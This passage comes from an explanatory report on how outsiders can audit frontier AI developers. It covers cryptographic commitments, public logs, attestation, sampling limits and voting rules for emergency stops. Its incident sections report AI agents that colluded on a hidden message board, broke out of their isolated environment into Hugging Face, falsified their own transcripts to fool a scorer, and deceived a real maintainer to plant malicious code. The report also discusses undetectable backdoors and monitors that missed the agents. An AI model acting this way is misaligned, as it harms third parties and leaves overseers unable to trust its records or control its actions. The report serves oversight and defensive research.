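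A figure of 1.97 is less than 2, so an auditor who checked only whether the public sentence was literally true might have passed it. METR thought the report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Comparing a developer's private and public wording takes little work once an auditor has both, and should probably be routine.

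### Keeping a finding up to date

METR published that review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it describes. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old rate, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in about seven and a half months.

Brundage and colleagues want "living assessments" that check things more often the faster they change. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so auditors can examine them in depth at intervals. A new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Software should monitor whatever can change overnight, such as how a model responds to customers' programs or its safeguard settings.

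METR has begun to do some of this. It reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025 and in March, May, October and November 2026, so its reviews are periodic but irregular. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September because their releases were approaching. METR lists nothing that looks like continuous automated monitoring by an outsider, and the nearest work it lists is its attacks on the companies' own monitoring.

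A review triggered by a model going on sale will miss any model that is never sold. Brinsa points out that one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment was the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees. An auditor would need to be notified of that day automatically, without waiting for the company to report it.

Findings also need a way to expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state its assumptions explicitly and lapse automatically when an important one stops holding. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a monitor catches 95 percent of simulated attacks. The finding depends on the assumption that the developer keeps the same model, monitoring software and set of tools for its agents. In May the developer gives the agents access to email. Nobody then knows whether the monitor still catches 95 percent, so the public page should mark the finding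 as lapsed, with the date and the reason, until somebody repeats the test.

Developers adjust their models constantly, so few audit findings would stay valid for a week if every small change cancelled them. A sensible rule might be to rerun a short automated test after each change and require a full review only when the results shift by more than a set threshold. The auditor should choose the threshold, because the developer would prefer a high one.

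All this assumes that an outsider can tell when something has changed without receiving it, a kind of problem cryptography is well suited to.

### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to reconstruct a file from its hash.

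A company can therefore commit to a document without showing it. It publishes the hash today, and when it later gives the document to an auditor, the auditor recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one. If the document is short or predictable, such as "serious incidents this quarter: 7", anyone can work out what it says by hashing the same sentence with 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matches. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number to the document before hashing it and keeps the number secret until it reveals the document.

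A match proves that the auditor is reading the document the company committed to on that date, but the document could still have been false from the start. A company could also commit to two contradictory versions and later produce whichever one suits it, unless the auditor insists on a single numbered series of commitments.

Commitments would suit redacted reports well. If METR had published a hash of each removed passage, a regulator who obtained a passage years later could confirm that nobody had rewritten it. Hashes also help an auditor tell whether its findings are out of date, since it can record the hash of the weights it tested and ask for the current one each day. But hashes are rather too sensitive for this, because converting the weights to another file format changes the hash completely, even if the model behaves exactly as before.

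### Public logs

A company that makes thousands of commitments needs to store them where it can't drop or replace one unnoticed. It can use an append-only log, a list where people can add entries but can't remove any without others noticing. Most such logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into one short value called the root.

Suppose a log has four entries: the hash of a model's weights (A), an incident report (B), an audit finding (C) and the approval of a release (D). H is the hash function.

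1. Hash each entry separately: a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D).
2. Join the results in pairs and hash each pair: ab = H(a, b) and cd = H(c, d).
3. Hash those two together to get the root: R = H(ab, cd).

The log's operator publishes R. To prove that the audit finding C is in the log, the operator gives the auditor C along with two hashes, d and ab. The auditor computes c from C, then cd from c and d, then the root from ab and cd, and checks that it equals R. The auditor never sees A, B or D. In a log of about a million entries, this kind of proof needs only 20 hashes.

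Suppose somebody adds a fifth entry, E. The new root is H(R, e), where e = H(E). Anyone who kept the old R can check that the new root contains it, and therefore that the first four entries are still there unchanged. If the company had meanwhile softened the incident report B, then b, ab and R would all be different, and the check would fail.

The operator might still cheat by showing one root to the auditor and another to the public. Several independent organisations can guard against this by keeping copies of the roots and comparing them.

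Browsers have depended on this design for years. When you visit a website, it presents a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that the encryption key belongs to that site. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built as Merkle trees, where website owners can look for certificates wrongly issued for their sites.

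Certificate logs depend on browsers for enforcement. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari refuse a new certificate that comes without signed receipts from recognised logs, so an unlogged certificate is nearly useless. An AI developer faces no similar consequence for leaving an incident out of its log. The log proves that nobody altered a record after making it, but not that the record was true to begin with or that the company recorded everything it should have.

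### Attestation

Attestation provides evidence from the hardware rather than from the company's staff. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. When the chip starts up, it hashes the software it loads. An auditor sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number together with the hash. The number is new each time, so the auditor can tell that the reply is not a recording. The auditor then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

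Attestation proves that a genuine chip reported running a particular piece of software at a particular time. It could help enforce public AI logs, much as browsers help enforce Certificate Transparency. If data centres had chips that would not load weights missing from a public log, an unlogged model could not run on them. But attestation covers only the chips that the auditor knows about, and the approved software may have flaws.

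noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* judges that attestation is ready now for showing an auditor that a model ran in a controlled environment, within the threats that the vendor says it covers. For the H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, sophisticated physical attacks are not among them. A bank renting chips in someone else's building may not mind. It is a more serious gap in an audit, where the party under suspicion owns the building, and it becomes worse still when the parties are rival states.

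### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An AI developer can use one to show that an output came from a model it committed to. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, then runs the model and produces a proof that those weights, with the given input, lead to the output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Checking doesn't require a data centre, because the proof is a zkSNARK, a type that is short and quick to verify.

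*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to test results. Outsiders normally have to trust the scores a developer reports for a private model. With a proof attached, they can confirm that a model with the committed weights produced the scores. An auditor could use the same method to check that the model a company sells is the one that passed the audit.

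The main obstacle has been the time it takes to produce a proof. In 2024 the best proofs for large language models still took thousands of times as long as running the model. noze cites a 2025 result of 150 seconds per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) for a small model, Llama-3 8B, on one processor core. At that speed, proving an answer of about 100 words would take more than five hours. Attestable, a newer system, has a self-reported speed of 53 tokens per second for the larger Gemma 4 31B on a single H100. The hardware and models differ too much for a comparison of the two figures to show how much proving has improved. As of August, the kind of proof Attestable uses had not been disclosed, so outsiders couldn't check whether its proofs are sound.

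In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) starts from the problem that users can't tell whether a routing service has secretly substituted another model to save money, or whether an attacker has tampered with the output. It suggests that proofs of inference could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, so an answer that costs one cent to produce would cost about 70 to 95 cents to prove.

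That is far too much for every answer but may be affordable for a sample. If an auditor demanded proof for one answer in 1,000, the developer's computing bill would rise by roughly 7 to 10 percent. If the developer had swapped in a different model for 1 percent of answers, 500 random checks would have less than a 1 percent chance of missing every swap. The developer must commit to each answer before it learns which ones the auditor will pick, or it could behave well only on those.

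A valid proof doesn't show whether the model is safe, whether the test was any good, or whether the company has another model that it never committed to. Nor would proofs have made up for the redactions in METR's assessment. In principle, Anthropic could have committed to its secret benchmark scores and proved that METR's method turns them into a figure of 1.9. But much of the uncertainty came from the choice of method. Other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and a proof can't establish which assumption is right.

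## What can an audit fail to detect?

Even an auditor with full access and an honest client can miss a dangerous behaviour. The simplest reason is that the behaviour may be too rare to occur in any of the runs the auditor watches.

### Rare failures

Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of its runs, and that no run affects any other. Each run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs in a row are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. After n clean runs, the auditor wants to know the largest p that is still believable. The usual convention is to discard any p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time, which puts the limit where

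(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and the limit on p is about 3/n.

After 300 clean runs, an auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the model fails in less than about 1 percent of runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about three divided by the number of clean runs. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean runs. A popular model might run a million times a day, so even that rate would mean 100 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about three million clean runs.

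For a chatbot that answers short questions, 30,000 runs are cheap. Agents cost more to test because a single task can take hours. If each run costs $10, 30,000 runs cost $300,000 and three million cost $30 million. Auditors may have to repeat the runs if the model changes.

An audit also misses any failure that the grader doesn't recognise. If the grader catches a fraction d of failures, a run looks clean with probability 1 − dp, and the limit becomes 3/(dn). If the grader misses half the failures, the auditor needs 60,000 clean-looking runs to rule out the same one-in-10,000 behaviour. In practice, the auditor may know d only roughly.

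Auditors can also use tasks designed to provoke failures. This often finds a problem much faster than random sampling. But if no failures occur, the rule of three can't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the runs were not a random sample of it. The rule also doesn't hold when agents influence one another, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### Tests that differ from real use

A clean record puts an upper bound on the failure rate only under conditions like those of the test. Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and the software around a model can change its behaviour even when it doesn't recognise one. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise computer infrastructure while working on the same kind of task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT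 customers get (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

With a gap that large, an auditor can easily make the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues describe. Suppose the customer version fails once in 100,000 runs and the internal version once in 1,000. An auditor who runs the customer version 30,000 times will probably see no failures, while the same number of runs of the internal version would produce about 30.

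Research on loss of control has a similar weakness, since none of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues graded scored high on realism. Three of the reviewers separately scored each study on each property it tested, using a fixed list of questions, and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" score on any criterion made a study "speculative" on that property.

Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments and several independent demonstrations, but it was graded only "weakly plausible" because the models might have been matching patterns in artificial prompts without pursuing any goal. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, got the same grade based on two studies. Agency, persuasion, self-preservation and goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation) were also graded "weakly plausible". The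 two studies of self-replication contradicted each other.

The exception was situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, including whether it is being tested. The review rates this "weakly implausible", but that rating gives an auditor little reassurance. The studies struggle to tell whether a model knows about itself or has memorised facts about itself, so stricter scoring would change the rating to "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

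The reviewed models also date from mid-2025 or earlier. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had read a paper about the test they were taking and were planning around how they expected the grader to work.

Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which tends to favour striking results, so a bias towards sceptical studies can't explain the cautious grades. They advise regulators to put more weight on tests of whether models deceive and less on models' self-reports.

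### What mathematics rules out

Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits an auditor's ability to avoid sampling by analysing a program and proving that it can never do harm. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

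For example, suppose somebody had a perfect checker for the property "never sends the weights out of the building". Given any program P, you could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then sends the weights out. The new program breaks the rule if and only if P finishes. The checker would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

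The theorem does not rule out proving something about a single program, and an auditor has only one to check. A useful checker can also answer "don't know", as long as its other answers are right. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A model of fixed size that reads prompts of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle an auditor could try them all. In practice there are far too many, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

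Proofs are more practical for small systems. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved properties of neural networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had only 300 internal processing units. Frontier models are far larger, and nobody has turned "does not undermine human control" into a formula that a computer could check.

Designers can also place the model behind a component simple enough to verify, such as a gate that releases a file only after two people sign for it. A proof about the gate holds however clever the model is, but it covers only files that go through the gate. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment its agents were using in July 2026, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in another company's software inside it.

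Finite size also doesn't protect an auditor from a developer who hides something on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They prove two results, both of which rely on standard assumptions in cryptography:

- If the auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. Finding a trigger would be as hard as forging a digital signature.
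- For certain simple kinds of network, the trainer can hide a backdoor even from an auditor who reads every weight and all the training data. No test that runs in a reasonable time can tell the tampered network from an honest one.

The result about reading the weights is worse for auditors, because a finished model contains nothing else to inspect. But the 2022 proof covers only those simple networks, which are very different from a frontier language model. Both results also assume a trainer who sets out to deceive, and neither shows that ordinary training produces such backdoors.

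An auditor may be able to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible for some tasks whose correct answers follow a simple enough mathematical pattern. An auditor could also examine the training as well as the finished model. The backdoor that can't be detected by reading the weights depends on tampering with random numbers during training, so an auditor could block it by supplying those numbers and confirming that the developer used them. An audit at AAL-4, which has to rule out deception by the company, would probably need checks of this kind.

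### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The reasons OpenAI failed to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face were much more ordinary. Several people at the company had each seen part of the problem, some of them weeks earlier, but nobody had put the parts together.

The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it intended the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, along with a shorter public account, and together they give this sequence:

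| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left the first unauthorised message for other agents | Nobody on record |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet from tasks where OpenAI had not allowed it | An internal team saw some of this and some of the messages |
| 27 June | Agents probed the research network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
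| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service | OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents got online again and set up a new message board | Nobody on record |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
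| 19 July | Agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI compared evidence with Hugging Face | Both companies saw the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June already knew that agents were using an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand why the messages mattered. If an auditor had interviewed one of those leaders on 6 July, they could honestly have described a security flaw that the company had found and was fixing. To learn about the board, the auditor would have needed to talk to the team that saw the messages in May or read the on-call records from June.

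OpenAI accepts in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The public account, published the same day, says "should have" instead of "could have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Two employees emailed warnings about security to senior executives months before the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), with reporting by three New York Times journalists. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety.

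OpenAI also had software that might have caught the agents. The company used it to monitor its models' chains of thought during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be a little optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring methods with hindsight during the investigation. An auditor could have tested the software and found that it worked well without asking which runs it covered.

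The problem had begun during training. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common over the run. Some of those attempts had earned rewards. Unauthorised communication between agents had also increased.

Broken tasks in the test made matters worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and at least some of these were impossible. Ninety-three percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in were among those 198. An auditor who checked the test for broken tasks might have removed much of the pressure to cheat, although agents should behave well even when a task has no solution.

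Hugging Face's records of the attack were good enough to reconstruct more than 17,000 events and show that an AI agent system was responsible, but not to identify the model behind it, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) explains. The link to OpenAI's model emerged when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen login details it had found, and Hugging Face recognised some that it had already replaced.

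### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI then invited three outsiders to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They believed the scorer would check how they had found each answer. It didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

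These numbers show what can go wrong with the rule of three. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the group. Running each agent alone would have given an auditor little idea of what hundreds of them would do together.

The agents had also deliberately falsified entries in more than 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined. All the successful cases they found were small experiments, and when agents gave a reason for wanting to alter their transcripts, it was to fool the scorer, not people. The falsification still matters for audits because a transcript is usually the main evidence of what an agent did.

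The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that they took some time to notice, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They found no case of it lying in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

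They did check whether they had been given most of the relevant data. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. The check is useful because it doesn't rely on the company's assurance that the data is complete. Their first set of about 285 transcripts was much less complete, and they got the larger set only after OpenAI invited them back.

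Scope was a more serious limit than time. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. These did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it detected and handled the incident, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

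An accurate report on the Hugging Face break-in alone would not have shown readers how many other cases there were. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. OpenAI later came to see it as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. By late September, a broader search had led the company to notify dozens of outside parties about misaligned activity by its models, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The search was still going on, and the Hugging Face break-in remained the most severe case OpenAI had found.

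OpenAI also had trouble finding every version of the model. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family had shut down. Six days later the company found another, little-used version and shut that down too. An auditor who accepted the first report would have had an incomplete list of versions, even though the company was already looking hard.

### Tests that cause harm

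The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, had its own incident that same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived the person responsible for approving it. That person refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

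AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the agents did not break out of anything. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision soon enough. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

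Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. The remaining five models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 7 percent, even if all five models behave alike. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

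Experts disagree about how much this incident reveals about the models. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that talk of agents "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind such cases: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." AISI's account partly supports Mitchell, since a mistake in some of the instructions led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, thinks similar behaviour in models from several developers points to a problem that is hard to train away.

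A real person received the malicious code, but AISI can't yet tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If the agents thought it was an exercise, their behaviour may be a poor guide to what they would do elsewhere.

Meta and Anthropic have also had accidents in which tests connected to the internet by mistake. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but all lacked monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. Hobbhahn considers AISI's experiment reasonable practice but agrees that dedicated monitoring should have been running from the start.

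Stricter isolation would make tests safer but could make them less realistic. AISI is trying to keep them realistic by controlling internet access more finely, watching tests as they run and checking that each task has a legitimate solution. It also plans an independent review by METR and is searching its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

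## Who should be able to overrule the system, and how many must agree?

When a security tool raised an alert at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A collective override would move some decisions like this from a single team to a wider group. That group has to be able to act within minutes in an emergency, but it shouldn't be able to shut down a useful service by mistake or take over the system for its own purposes. No single voting rule meets all these requirements well, because overruling a system can mean four different things.

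### Four powers

The power to stop lets keyholders halt the system or slow it down. If they use it wrongly, people temporarily lose a service, which may be a nuisance or, in a hospital, much worse.

The power to restart ends a stop. Used wrongly, it puts a dangerous system back to work.

Whoever can change the system's instructions determines what it does. Someone with bad intentions would most want this power, because a system with new instructions might be useful to them, while a stopped system would not.

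Changing the group of keyholders must require at least as much agreement as any other decision the group makes. If any three of five keyholders can replace a member, three allies could replace the other two with friends and then control all five votes, even on decisions that require unanimity.

Most of the public debate has been about stopping AI systems. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers want kill switches but leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, does specify who. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown "in consultation with" two other officials. Consultation is weaker than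 a vote, so this looks like a k-of-n rule with k = 1, in which the Secretary alone decides.

### How secret sharing enforces the rule

A company could ignore a k-of-n rule written into its policies, but cryptography can make the rule much harder to ignore. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

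Shamir's solution makes the secret a curve's value at x = 0 and gives each keyholder the curve's value at a different point. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a curve whose equation has powers of x up to k − 1.

In a toy version, the secret is the number 7, and any three of five keyholders can recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13. Real schemes use far larger numbers.

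1. Pick two random numbers, say 2 and 5, and write q(x) = 7 + 2x + 5x². The secret is q(0).
2. Give the five keyholders one share each: q(1) = 1, q(2) = 5, q(3) = 6, q(4) = 4 and q(5) = 12.
3. Any three can now recover the secret. The first three would calculate q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3) = 3 − 15 + 6 = −6, which is 7 modulo 13.

If only the first two meet, they can work out only that q(0) = q(3) + 1. But q(3) could be any number from 0 to 12, and each would give a different secret, so they learn nothing about which secret is correct.

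The group can easily issue new shares of the same secret by choosing a new curve, and a stolen old share won't work with the new ones. It can also give some people more weight by giving them more shares. In Shamir's example, a company president holds three shares, a vice-president two and an executive one, so the president can sign cheques alone.

One weakness is that the machine that combines the shares briefly holds the whole secret. Another method avoids this by having each keyholder sign the order separately while software counts the signatures. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests such a system for halting AI agents, with three keyholders and 1,000 orders in each scenario. The software rejected every order with too few signatures and caught attempts to count one person's key twice.

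Showing that the software counts three keys correctly doesn't show that three different people control them. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) compares two versions of a company's two-of-three approval rule. In one version, the approvers' credentials share a recovery process, so whoever controls that process can supply both approvals, even though the rule formally requires two people. An IT department that can reset everyone's password could do this.

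Secret sharing is also better suited to restarting a system than to stopping one, because it prevents an action until enough people agree. One way round this is to make stopping the default. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that data-centre chips could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop operating if it didn't arrive. If the message needed approval from four of five keyholders, any two could stop the system by withholding theirs, assuming the chips obeyed. The drawback is that a missed approval would have the same effect as a deliberate refusal. If each keyholder independently missed one approval in ten by accident, about 8 percent of the messages would not be sent.

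### An example with five keyholders

Suppose a stop needs active votes from k of five keyholders. In a real emergency, each responds in time with probability 0.9. In a false alarm, each wrongly votes to stop with probability 0.05. For now, assume they decide independently.

For k = 3, the stop succeeds if three, four or five keyholders respond. There are ten ways to choose which three respond, so exactly three do so with probability 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.073. The probability of exactly four is 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.328, and the probability of all five is 0.9⁵ = 0.590. Adding these gives a 0.991 probability that the stop succeeds. The same method gives the rest of the table.

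| Votes needed (k) | Probability that a needed stop succeeds | Probability of a false stop | Keyholders who can block a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99999 | 0.226 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.9995 | 0.023 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 0.0012 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.919 | 0.00003 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.0000003 | 1 |

Requiring unanimity would be a bad rule for an emergency stop because it would fail about four times in ten. If any one voter could stop the system alone, it would shut down in almost a quarter of false alarms. Requiring two or three votes looks sensible, and the choice between them depends on how harmful a missed emergency would be compared with a needless shutdown.

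If one alarm in 100 is real, there are 99 false alarms for every real one. Lowering the threshold from three votes to two prevents 0.0081 missed stops per real emergency but adds 0.0214 false stops per false alarm. The lower threshold is therefore better if a missed emergency does more than about 260 times as much harm as a false stop. Stopping a chatbot for an hour probably does little enough harm to justify the lower threshold if the alternative is a serious attack on a power grid, but stopping a system that runs the grid for an hour may do too much.

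James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave a general version of this reasoning in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They distinguish two costs of collective decisions. External costs fall on people who didn't agree to the decision, and they shrink as the rule requires more people to agree. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, and they grow as the threshold rises, especially near unanimity, where each holdout can demand concessions. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two. It should therefore be low for an emergency stop, where the main danger is delay, and high for new instructions, where the main danger is harm to people who never agreed to them.

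### Mistakes that everyone makes together

The figures in the table are too optimistic, because keyholders often read the same reports. Suppose that in one out of ten real emergencies, a misleading report convinces all five keyholders that nothing is wrong. If three votes are needed, the probability of a successful stop falls from 0.991 to 0.9 × 0.991 = 0.892.

Adding keyholders barely helps. A five-of-nine rule would raise the figure to 0.899, and no group that relied on the report could get above 0.9. Halving the number of misleading reports would raise the figure to 0.942 with the original five people. Shared error also matters for false alarms. If one in 100 false alarms were convincing enough to fool everyone, the probability of a false stop would rise almost tenfold, from 0.0012 to 0.011. Because shared error matters more than group size, a second source of information will usually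 be a better use of money than extra keyholders.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved in 1785 that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if each voter is independently right with the same probability, and that probability is above one half. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 68 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time. A misleading report can push every voter's probability below one half at once, which makes a larger group more likely to be wrong. The theorem also doesn't account for one mistake being worse than the other, so it doesn't establish that a simple majority is the right threshold for stopping the system.

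In July 2026, OpenAI's leaders didn't know about the agents' message board, so five keyholders given the same briefing would have been no better informed than one. A keyholder in direct contact with Hugging Face might have heard of the break-in sooner. Auditors can be another separate source of information, as long as they don't get all of it from the same managers.

### Traitors in the group

Some keyholders may be dishonest. Computer scientists study this as the Byzantine generals problem. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent.

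Three generals can't reliably agree on a plan if one is a traitor, as lecture notes from Imperial College London explain. If the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat", the first lieutenant can't tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals, so a group needs at least four members to withstand one traitor and seven to withstand two.

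The 3f + 1 bound applies when a traitor can misreport what someone else said. If everyone signs their messages and nobody can forge a signature, the 1982 paper shows that loyal generals can reach agreement despite any number of traitors, provided messages arrive on time. If an attacker can delay messages indefinitely, the bound applies even with signatures.

An emergency stop is an easier problem because there is only one possible order and receiving it twice does no harm. The group needs to be large enough that f traitors can neither force a stop by themselves nor prevent the others from ordering one. This takes 2f + 1 members, so a three-of-five rule withstands two traitors.

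New instructions are harder because keyholders could approve two contradictory sets. Any two groups of three chosen from the same five people share at least one member. If that person is a traitor, they could sign one set of instructions with two colleagues and a different set with the other two, so that two data centres receive conflicting orders with valid signatures. If the rule requires four signatures, any two groups share at least three members, so a single traitor can't do this. This is a good reason to require four of five for instructions even where three is enough for a stop.

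*Governable AI* (2025) proposes a similar rule for changing what an AI system may do. A separate component enforces the system's rules and accepts new ones only with a valid digital signature. For extra security, it could require signatures from any M of N authorised people. The design protects the rules from tampering, but M authorised people could still approve bad ones.

### Easy to stop, hard to restart

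Since a wrong stop usually does less harm than a wrong restart, a natural design is to let a few people stop the system but require many to restart it. Keyholders can then stop the system on incomplete evidence and investigate while it is off. A manager who wants to restart it before a product launch also has to convince most of the group.

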